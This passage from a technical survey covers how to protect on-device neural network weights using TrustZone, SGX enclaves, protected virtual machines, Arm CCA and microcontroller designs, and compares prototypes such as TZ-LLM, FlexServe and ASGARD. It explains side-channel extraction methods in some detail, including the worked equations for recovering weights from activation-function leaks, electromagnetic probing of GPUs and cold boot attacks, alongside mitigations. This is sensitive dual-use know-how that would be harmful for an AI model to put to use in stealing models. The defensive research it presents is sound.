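These results do not imply that a cache attack can copy a network. One large layer of VGG-16 occupies 64 MiB, compared with 16 bytes for a 128-bit key. Ordinary matrix multiplication also reads every weight in a fixed order, so the pattern of reads reveals the size of the matrix but not its values.

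Designers can reduce cache leakage by clearing the cache whenever the processor leaves the secure world. This may not be enough if several cores share a cache, because an attacker on another core can monitor it while the secure program is running. Giving each world its own part of the cache prevents this, but leaves each with less cache.

Someone with physical access to a phone, including its owner, may also be able to read the shielded weights from its memory chips. TrustZone has no built-in memory encryption, so the weights are stored there unencrypted unless the phone's maker adds encryption. In a cold boot attack, the attacker restarts the device or cuts its power, then reads the memory before its contents fade.

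Two research systems, CaSE and Ginseng, address this by encrypting data before it leaves the processor. CaSE runs a trusted application entirely from the cache, so the shielded part of a network would have to fit there. Ginseng keeps selected variables in the processor's registers, which can hold a secret such as SOTER's scale factor but not a layer of weights.

An attacker with physical access to the device can also interfere with its operation. In *Breaking Cross-world isolation on ARM TrustZone*, Mishra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2022) used electromagnetic pulses to make OP-TEE load a malicious trusted application that they had signed themselves.

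### How an activation function can reveal weights

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) showed that a network's own arithmetic can leak its weights even when the whole network runs inside an Intel SGX enclave. The attacker controlled the operating system and chose the network's inputs but did not need to see its outputs.

The attack exploits activation functions, the non-linear functions that follow a layer's multiplication. Many of them use the exponential function, whose result is too large for a 32-bit number when the input exceeds about 88.7 and too close to zero when the input is below about −104. SGX's mathematics library stops early in both cases, so the number of instructions it runs depends on the input.

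Under SGX, the operating system manages an enclave's memory in 4 KiB blocks called pages. The operating system can interrupt the enclave after every instruction and see which pages it has used. Spielman and colleagues did this with an existing tool, SGX-Step, and counted the instructions in each call to the exponential function.

Suppose a neuron has one input, an unknown weight w and an unknown bias b. The attacker varies the input until the function switches between its normal and early-stopping behaviour. If the upper switch occurs at 44 and the lower one at −52.35, then

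44w + b = 88.7

−52.35w + b = −104

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 96.35w = 192.7, so w = 2 and b = 0.7. A neuron with 11 inputs has 12 unknowns, so the attacker needs 12 such equations.

The main test used a small network that predicted insurance costs. Spielman and colleagues recovered all 1,200 weights and biases in its first layer, which had 100 neurons with 11 inputs each. With 20 search steps per parameter, the average error was below 1%, although the largest error was more than 500 times the average. By their formula, this takes 24,000 runs of the network, plus more to find good starting points. Running the search to its limit took 55 steps per parameter and greatly reduced the largest errors.

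Deeper layers were harder to attack because the attacker could not choose their inputs directly. The sigmoid, a common activation function, outputs only numbers between 0 and 1, which are often too small to make the next layer cross a threshold. In a second network, the researchers obtained some information about the second layer but could not determine the signs they needed to solve for its weights.

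They also checked widely used machine-learning libraries. The sigmoid function leaked in PyTorch and in the small version of TensorFlow that they had used in the enclave. ReLU did not leak in that version with the usual compiler settings, but only because optimising the code for speed happened to remove the leak. When they turned the optimisations off, ReLU leaked too.

If the enclave leaks a ReLU's behavior, the attacker learns only whether the ReLU's input is above zero. The equations the attacker can write for a neuron's weights and bias therefore all have zero on the right-hand side, so solving them recovers those values only up to a common scale factor. That may be enough for a working copy, because the next layer can compensate for the scale.

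Spielman and colleagues recommend writing activation functions so that they run the same instructions and access the same memory for every input. Cryptographic libraries already do this to protect keys. Limiting the range of inputs or the number of queries would make the attack harder. A recent SGX feature, AEX-Notify, can stop the attacker from counting single instructions, but some page accesses remain visible to the operating system.

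### What applies to TrustZone

Spielman and colleagues did not test TrustZone, and their method would not work there unchanged. TrustZone's secure operating system manages a trusted application's memory, so Linux does not get the same record of page accesses. The researchers point out that attackers have obtained such records from two server technologies, AMD SEV and Intel TDX.

The underlying weakness could still exist on a phone. A trusted application that uses an ordinary math library may run different instructions for different inputs, and the shared cache or branch predictor could reveal some of those differences. These measurements would be noisier than an exact instruction count. The published cache attacks on TrustZone make such a leak plausible, but they recovered encryption keys, not network weights.

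Partial shielding could also remove the main obstacle that Spielman's group faced in deeper layers. DarkneTZ's shielded layers receive their activations from the normal world, so an attacker who controls Linux can replace those activations with any values. The attacker can then choose inputs to the first shielded layer as freely as to the first layer of the whole network. A design that checks the GPU's results could reject the false values.

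Many weight-disguising schemes restore a layer's true output inside the enclave before applying the activation function. If that function leaks, an attacker can learn about the original weights without undoing the disguise.

### Electromagnetic signals from the graphics chip

Processors also emit electromagnetic radiation that varies with the numbers they process. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) measured this radiation from GPUs. They used correlation power analysis, in which the attacker guesses a weight, predicts how the chip's energy use should vary across known inputs, and compares the predictions with measurements. The correct guess should give the closest match.

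Researchers held a probe close to the exposed chip of an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for AI applications. The computer was running a network with two convolutional layers, each with 32 filters of 3 by 3 weights. They extracted weights from the chip's Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the multiplication in large networks. Earlier attacks had targeted the GPU's general-purpose circuits.

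GPUs are difficult to measure because they run many calculations at once. The researchers exploited this parallelism by modelling the combined energy use of 32 calculations that run together. They also combined measurements from different calculations that use the same weight, as happens when a filter slides across an image.

In a more exploratory test, they detected signals related to a language model from an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card 100 cm away, through glass. This suggests the attacker may not need to touch the device.

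These emissions add little risk to the offloaded part when the attacker owns the phone, because the owner can already read its weights from memory. They matter more when the attacker is near the device but cannot control its software. If the company has disguised the weights, the GPU's radiation can reveal only the disguised version. Fresh activation masks should also hinder an outside attacker, who would not know the numbers entering the GPU.

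The shielded part could be a more valuable target. It runs on the phone's ordinary processor, which also emits radiation, and in designs such as DarkneTZ the attacker knows the activations that enter it. Correlation power analysis requires such known inputs. Researchers have used this method to extract weights from simple microcontrollers, but Horvath and colleagues did not try it on an enclave.

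### What a smaller enclave program exposes

Partial shielding lets a company put less code in the enclave, which leaves less room for mistakes. It avoids moving a large accelerator driver into the secure world, for example. But it does not reduce the code already there. Cerdeira and colleagues counted about 210,000 lines of code in OP-TEE and the secure monitor together on the HiKey 960, the board used to test DarkneTZ. Splitting a network also requires the trusted application to accept intermediate results from the normal world, and poor checking of incoming data was the most common kind of error in their study.

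The operations that stay in the enclave are also more likely to leak information than the ones that leave it. The table below shows what an observer could learn from instruction or memory patterns if the programmer takes no precautions. Spielman's group tested only the activation functions, and the other entries follow from how the operations work.

| Operation in the enclave | What the pattern could reveal |
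|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix multiplication | The size of the layer |
| Exponential or sigmoid | When the input crosses certain values |
| ReLU | Whether the input is above zero |
| Secret shuffle | The order of the columns |
| Correction of a few secret weights | The positions of those weights |

The shuffle is a serious risk for schemes such as TransLinkGuard and ShadowNet. A simple program moves each number to an address given by the secret order, so the sequence of addresses reveals that order. An attacker watching the cache can usually see only which group of neighbouring addresses the program used, but could combine this with the public base model to narrow down the order.

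A programmer can hide the order with a Beneš network, a fixed pattern of conditional swaps that touches the same addresses for every shuffle. Shuffling 4,096 numbers this way takes 47,104 swap steps instead of 4,096 moves. That is still far less work than the 16.8 million multiplications in a layer of that size, so the protection should be practical inside the enclave. The published speeds do not include it.

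## Fitting the whole model into a protected environment, 2025–2026

Designers split networks because TrustZone has little secure memory and normally cannot use a phone's accelerator. In 2025 and 2026, researchers built three prototypes that protect every weight and avoid both limits on existing Arm boards. TZ-LLM enlarges TrustZone's secure memory for each request, FlexServe hides scattered pages of ordinary memory from Linux, and ASGARD runs the model in a protected virtual machine. An attacker who controls Linux then has no offloaded weights to copy or match against a public base model. But a flaw in the trusted software would still expose the whole network.

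### Claiming memory while the model loads

Wang and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who built TZ-LLM, first measured a simple TrustZone setup that loads the whole model for each request. Loading Llama-3-8B at 8 bits per weight took 11.6 seconds before any computation began. Starting the program took 2.3 seconds, allocating memory took up to 4.2 seconds, and decrypting the weights took 0.9 seconds. Reading the weights from storage took most of the remaining time.

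To obtain the contiguous memory that TrustZone requires, TZ-LLM uses a Linux feature called the contiguous memory allocator. Linux sets aside a range of addresses when the device starts. Other apps can use that range in the meantime, as long as Linux can move their data elsewhere. TZ-LLM claims the range one block at a time:

1. The secure operating system asks Linux for a block and checks that it directly follows the previous one.
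2. Linux reads encrypted weights from storage straight into the block.
3. The secure operating system extends the protected region over the block, which locks Linux out.
4. The trusted application decrypts the weights.

Linux can access the weights only while they are encrypted. After the model finishes answering, TZ-LLM releases memory blocks from the end of the range, so the memory it keeps stays contiguous. If the phone has memory to spare, TZ-LLM keeps the weights of the first layers so that the next request can start on those while the rest load.

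A language model uses its layers in the same order every time, so TZ-LLM can prepare later layers while it computes earlier ones. The neural processing unit (NPU) does the matrix multiplication. The processor claims memory, decrypts weights and runs the remaining operations, such as attention. It runs any computation that is ready first, and otherwise prepares the weights needed soonest. Wang and colleagues divided the claiming and decrypting into small pieces so that a waiting computation can interrupt them.

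The share of loading time this hides depends on prompt length. TZ-LLM took 2.5% to 22.3% longer to produce its first word than an unprotected model that also loads from storage when prompts had 32 tokens, 22.2% to 55.3% longer with 128 tokens, and 10.2% to 15.2% longer with 512. The processor has time to claim and decrypt memory while it waits for storage on short prompts or for computation on long ones. It has less idle time at medium lengths.

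TZ-LLM is less suited to mixture-of-experts models. These models use only some of their weights for each token, but TZ-LLM loads all of them because it cannot predict which ones will be needed.

### Lending the NPU to the secure world

Moving the NPU's whole Linux driver into the secure world would add a large amount of trusted code and require restarting the driver at each switch, which takes 32 milliseconds. Launching a job needs very little of the driver, so Wang and colleagues wrote a secure driver of about 1,000 lines that only launches jobs. The Linux driver still handles scheduling and power management.

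When the language model needs the NPU, the secure driver prepares the job in secure memory and puts an empty "shadow job" in Linux's queue. When the shadow job reaches the front, Linux hands over the NPU. The secure driver blocks Linux from the NPU's controls, waits for any earlier job to finish and only then lets the NPU read secure memory. If the NPU got access sooner, a job an attacker had already started could copy the weights out.

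A hostile Linux could also try to run a secure job twice or in the wrong order. The secure driver numbers its jobs and rejects any that Linux schedules out of turn. When a job ends, the driver returns the NPU to Linux, which deletes the shadow job.

Wang and colleagues tested TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a board with a Rockchip RK3588 chip and 16 GB of memory. They ran four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on prompts from three collections of realistic tasks:

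| TZ-LLM compared with | Time to first word | Speed of later words |
|---|---|---|
| Simple TrustZone run, processor only | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| Unprotected model loaded from storage | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| Unprotected model already in memory | 8.1–21.2% longer on two collections | 1.3–4.9% slower |

On the third collection, which has shorter prompts, the overhead relative to a model already in memory was 2.5 to 3.7 times. That comparison matters for an assistant people use all day, because a phone maker might keep its model loaded. Keeping part of the model in secure memory reduces the delay but leaves less memory for other apps.

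### Hiding scattered pages from Linux

FlexServe, from the same university, can protect pages anywhere in memory, so it doesn't need a contiguous region. Wu and colleagues use the processor's virtualisation hardware, which adds a second table of memory addresses beneath the one that Linux controls. A small program called the Flex-Monitor manages this second table. To protect a page, it removes the page from Linux's table, and the secure world then uses the page for weights.

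With half the board's 16 GB of memory already in use, FlexServe obtained 8 GB in 0.57 seconds, less than a tenth of the time needed to obtain contiguous memory. This amount of background use is realistic, because a 16 GB OnePlus 12 phone had 8.83 GB in use immediately after starting.

Linux still determines when other apps need the memory back. FlexServe then selects which pages to return, starting with model weights because it can erase them and reload them from storage later. It must encrypt and save its stored results for earlier tokens before releasing their pages. With this arrangement, other applications kept 97.2% of their normal performance. In a separate test, a database on the same board fell from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second when the secure world held 8 GB permanently.

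FlexServe also reuses the Linux NPU driver instead of adding a second one. During a secure job, the Flex-Monitor moves the driver into a sandbox that Linux cannot reach and restricts the NPU to protected pages. Switching takes 0.21 milliseconds. Linux can alter the driver while the NPU is in ordinary use, and Wu and colleagues describe no check of its code at the switch. The protection therefore depends on the limits set by the sandbox and the Flex-Monitor.

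Wang's group had considered and rejected a second address table for TZ-LLM, partly because it slows down every other app while it is active. They measured an average slowdown of 2.0%, with a maximum of 9.8%. Wu's group measured 2.46% on a different set of programs, and its system switches the table off when no one has used the model for a while. Before the table is switched on again, the part of the Flex-Monitor in the most privileged firmware checks the rest of the monitor for tampering. This takes about 3 milliseconds. Any weights left in memory would be readable while the table is off, so the system has to erase them before the table goes off and load them again for the next request.

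Wu and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on a NanoPC-T6 board. With nothing kept in memory between requests, FlexServe produced its first word on average 7.15 times as fast as a simple TrustZone run. It was 1.85 times as fast as an improved version that overlapped loading with computation and used the NPU but still needed contiguous memory. FlexServe produced later words 3.01% more slowly than an unprotected model.

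The improved version resembles TZ-LLM, but Wu and colleagues did not run TZ-LLM. FlexServe's lead depends on how much of the phone's memory is in use. With no background load, the two versions took about the same time to produce the first word, because Linux could find contiguous memory quickly.

### A virtual machine with its own accelerator

TZ-LLM and FlexServe both run the model in TrustZone's secure world. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead runs it in a virtual machine with its own small copy of Linux. It extends protected KVM, a system in recent versions of Android that uses a small trusted hypervisor to stop the phone's main Linux from reading a virtual machine's memory.

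ASGARD's main addition is control of the NPU. Accelerators read memory without going through the processor, and a separate circuit translates the addresses they use. ASGARD's hypervisor takes control of that circuit when the phone starts. It gives the NPU to one virtual machine at a time, blocks other devices from reading that machine's memory, and resets the NPU before anything else can use it.

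The guest is an ordinary Linux system, so it can run the chip maker's NPU software unchanged, which matters because much of that software is closed. Wu's group could not fit FlexServe's optimisations into Rockchip's closed NPU runtime and had to rely on a community project that had reverse-engineered the chip.

Virtualisation adds a delay whenever the NPU reaches an operation it cannot perform, because the NPU interrupts the processor and the main Linux has to pass the interrupt on to the guest. Moon and colleagues rearranged each network to run several unsupported operations together. For one small language model, this cut the number of guest exits from 38 to 20 and the overhead from 33.88% to 3.26%.

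On a Rockchip RK3588S board, six networks took between 1.36% less and 6.07% more time to run with ASGARD than without protection. The speedup came from the rearrangement, which the unprotected version lacked. All six networks were small, and the virtual machine had 512 MB of memory, so these tests do not show how ASGARD would handle a model with billions of parameters.

Moon and colleagues also compared ASGARD with partial shielding. On MobileNet, ASGARD was 4.33 times as fast as their simulation of ShadowNet. After they removed the weight disguise from the simulation, ASGARD was still 1.43 times as fast, because ShadowNet repeatedly switches between the enclave and the accelerator. They left communication time out of both measurements, which favoured ShadowNet because it communicates more often.

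The main Linux can still observe when the NPU sends interrupts, which gives clues to the network's architecture. It could also send false interrupts, causing the guest to continue with unfinished results. Moon and colleagues doubt that an attacker could extract weights this way, and suggest that the hypervisor could verify the interrupts.

The virtual machine starts only if the owner has not unlocked the device to install other system software. Moon and colleagues exclude physical attacks because protected KVM does not encrypt memory.

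### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is a hardware design that would make much of this special software unnecessary. It keeps the processor's normal and secure worlds and adds a realm world, which holds protected virtual machines called realms, and a root world, which holds the firmware that keeps the other three apart.

According to *Confidential Computing on Arm* (Mordaunt, 2026), the root firmware keeps a table that assigns each page of memory to one world, and the hardware checks this table at every access. Pages can change worlds while the device is running, so a realm can grow without contiguous memory, and many realms can exist at once.

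CCA also prevents TrustZone's secure world from reading a realm's memory. In ASGARD and FlexServe, secure-world software can read all ordinary memory, so an attacker who takes over the secure world can read the model. Under CCA, a flaw in a secure-world payment or fingerprint application would no longer threaten the model, although a flaw in the root firmware still would.

*An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) ran eight models in realms, from a 9 MB image classifier to a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters. In this design, the company sends the model over an encrypted connection only after the realm has proved to the company which software it contains.

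Abdollahi and colleagues had no CCA hardware, so they used Arm's simulator and counted instructions. Realms needed at most 22% more instructions than ordinary virtual machines. The simulator does not accurately model caches or memory delays, and they describe their figures as preliminary. Realms also reduced the success of membership inference by 8.3% on average, compared with attacks that could read the weights. The reduction is modest partly because the attacker could still see the model's scores.

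A realm also needs access to an accelerator to run a large model quickly. CCA's device assignment extension lets a GPU or other device read a realm's memory only after proving its identity to the realm. Mordaunt reported in July 2026 that developers were still adding support for the extension to Linux.

Arm promotes CCA for personal devices as well as for the cloud, but a recent Arm processor may not have it, because WikiChip Fuse's *Arm Introduces Its Confidential Compute Architecture* describes it as an optional feature of Armv9.2. Abdollahi and colleagues found no compatible hardware of any kind in April 2025, and Wang and colleagues wrote in their 2026 paper that mobile devices lacked hardware for confidential virtual machines. Mordaunt's July 2026 account names no phone that offers CCA, so a company could not count on customers having it in late 2026.

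### Microcontrollers with 64 KB of secure memory

None of these methods works on the microcontrollers in sensors and other cheap devices. These chips have no memory management unit, the circuit that virtual machines and page tables depend on. They use a simpler version of TrustZone, called TrustZone-M.

In *VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) tested a board with 64 KB of secure memory and 192 KB of ordinary memory. Their small image classifier had 76 KB of weights, too many for the secure memory. They divided it as DarkneTZ would, treating the last three layers (39 KB) as private and leaving the rest readable.

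Partial shielding usually requires an inference engine in the secure world to run the private layers. On this board, an engine and its supporting code come to 34,865 lines, and a mistake in any of them could expose the device's keys. VECODI keeps the engine outside the secure world but stops other software from interfering with it:

1. Secure-world code checks that nobody has altered the engine or the readable weights. It marks their memory as secure and decrypts the private weights into another part of ordinary memory, which it also marks as secure.
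2. When an authorised user asks for an answer, it turns off interrupts, marks all this memory as non-secure again and starts the engine in the normal world.
3. The engine reads the sensor, runs the network and returns control to the secure world.
4. The secure-world code erases the engine's temporary data, marks the memory as secure and turns interrupts back on.

The chip has a single core, so with interrupts off no other program can run while the weights are readable. Other components can also read memory directly, so the design relies on a separate controller to restrict them. If the engine has a flaw, an attacker may still be able to extract the model, but the engine never has access to the secure world's own memory.

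This reduces the secure-world code to 1,523 lines. Running the network took 1,161.76 milliseconds, 0.83 more than without protection. VECODI can also produce a signed proof that the right engine and model gave the answer, which takes another 230 milliseconds.

The secure world also counts the model's answers and stops answering when the user reaches a limit set by the company. Such a device could therefore enforce the usual limit in theft experiments, under 1% of the training set, but few companies could sell a product that stopped working after a few hundred answers.

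VECODI would also work with a model whose weights are all private. Splitting the model saves memory, because the device can read the public weights from flash storage without copying them into working memory. But a thief can read those weights too, and Zhang's 2023 benchmark showed how useful a network's exposed layers can be.

### Full and partial shielding compared

The table compares two partial defences with four ways of protecting the whole model. The speeds come from different models and hardware, so small differences mean little.

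| Design | Trusted code it adds | What has to change | Speed compared with no protection | What an attacker in Linux sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | 112 lines in the secure operating system, a 1,000-line NPU driver and the llama.cpp inference engine | Secure operating system and Linux | First word 5–28% later; later words 1–5% slower | Answers, sizes of weight blocks, timing of NPU jobs |
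| FlexServe | 4,500-line monitor and 8,300-line inference program | Hypervisor, most privileged firmware, secure operating system and Linux | Later words 1–6% slower | Answers; side channels not studied |
| ASGARD | About 2,200 lines in a 12,000-line hypervisor, plus a 17.4 MB guest | Hypervisor and Linux; most privileged firmware unchanged | 1% faster to 6% slower | Labels, timing of NPU interrupts |
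| CCA realm | Root firmware, realm manager and guest | Processor and system software | Up to 22% more instructions, simulated | Answers |
| DarkneTZ | Code for the last layers | Trusted application only | 3–10% slower on the processor | Plain weights of all other layers |
| ShadowNet | Code for non-linear layers and removing the disguise | Trusted application and more secure memory | 60–160% slower | Disguised weights, masked activations |

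Full shielding exposes much less to the attacker than partial shielding, and on recent boards speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid it. Partial shielding still needs less trusted code than a complete language-model engine, but the difference is smaller than it seems because the shielded layers also need code to run them.

The clearest remaining advantage of shielding only part of the model is that it changes less of the phone's software. DarkneTZ needs only a new trusted application, while TZ-LLM needs a modified secure operating system and ASGARD a modified hypervisor. This matters most on older phones that no longer receive major updates. However, *Complementing Confidential Computing Environment for Applications on Arm CCA* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues) points out that outside developers have limited access to TrustZone, so shielding either part or all of the model usually requires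 the phone maker's help.

Partial shielding also suits phones with closed accelerator software and no suitable hypervisor, because the driver can stay in the normal world. Even with a hypervisor, each chip requires separate engineering work. On Google's Pixel 6, for example, ASGARD would have to request an accelerator reset through the secure world, which could slow switching.

Moon and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that TrustZone-based model protection had "not seen adoption in practice". They inferred this from studies in which researchers copied models from the memory of running apps, which is weak evidence about any models that phone makers protect in their own software. TZ-LLM, FlexServe and VECODI are prototypes on development boards, and their papers name no vendor that ships full or partial shielding.
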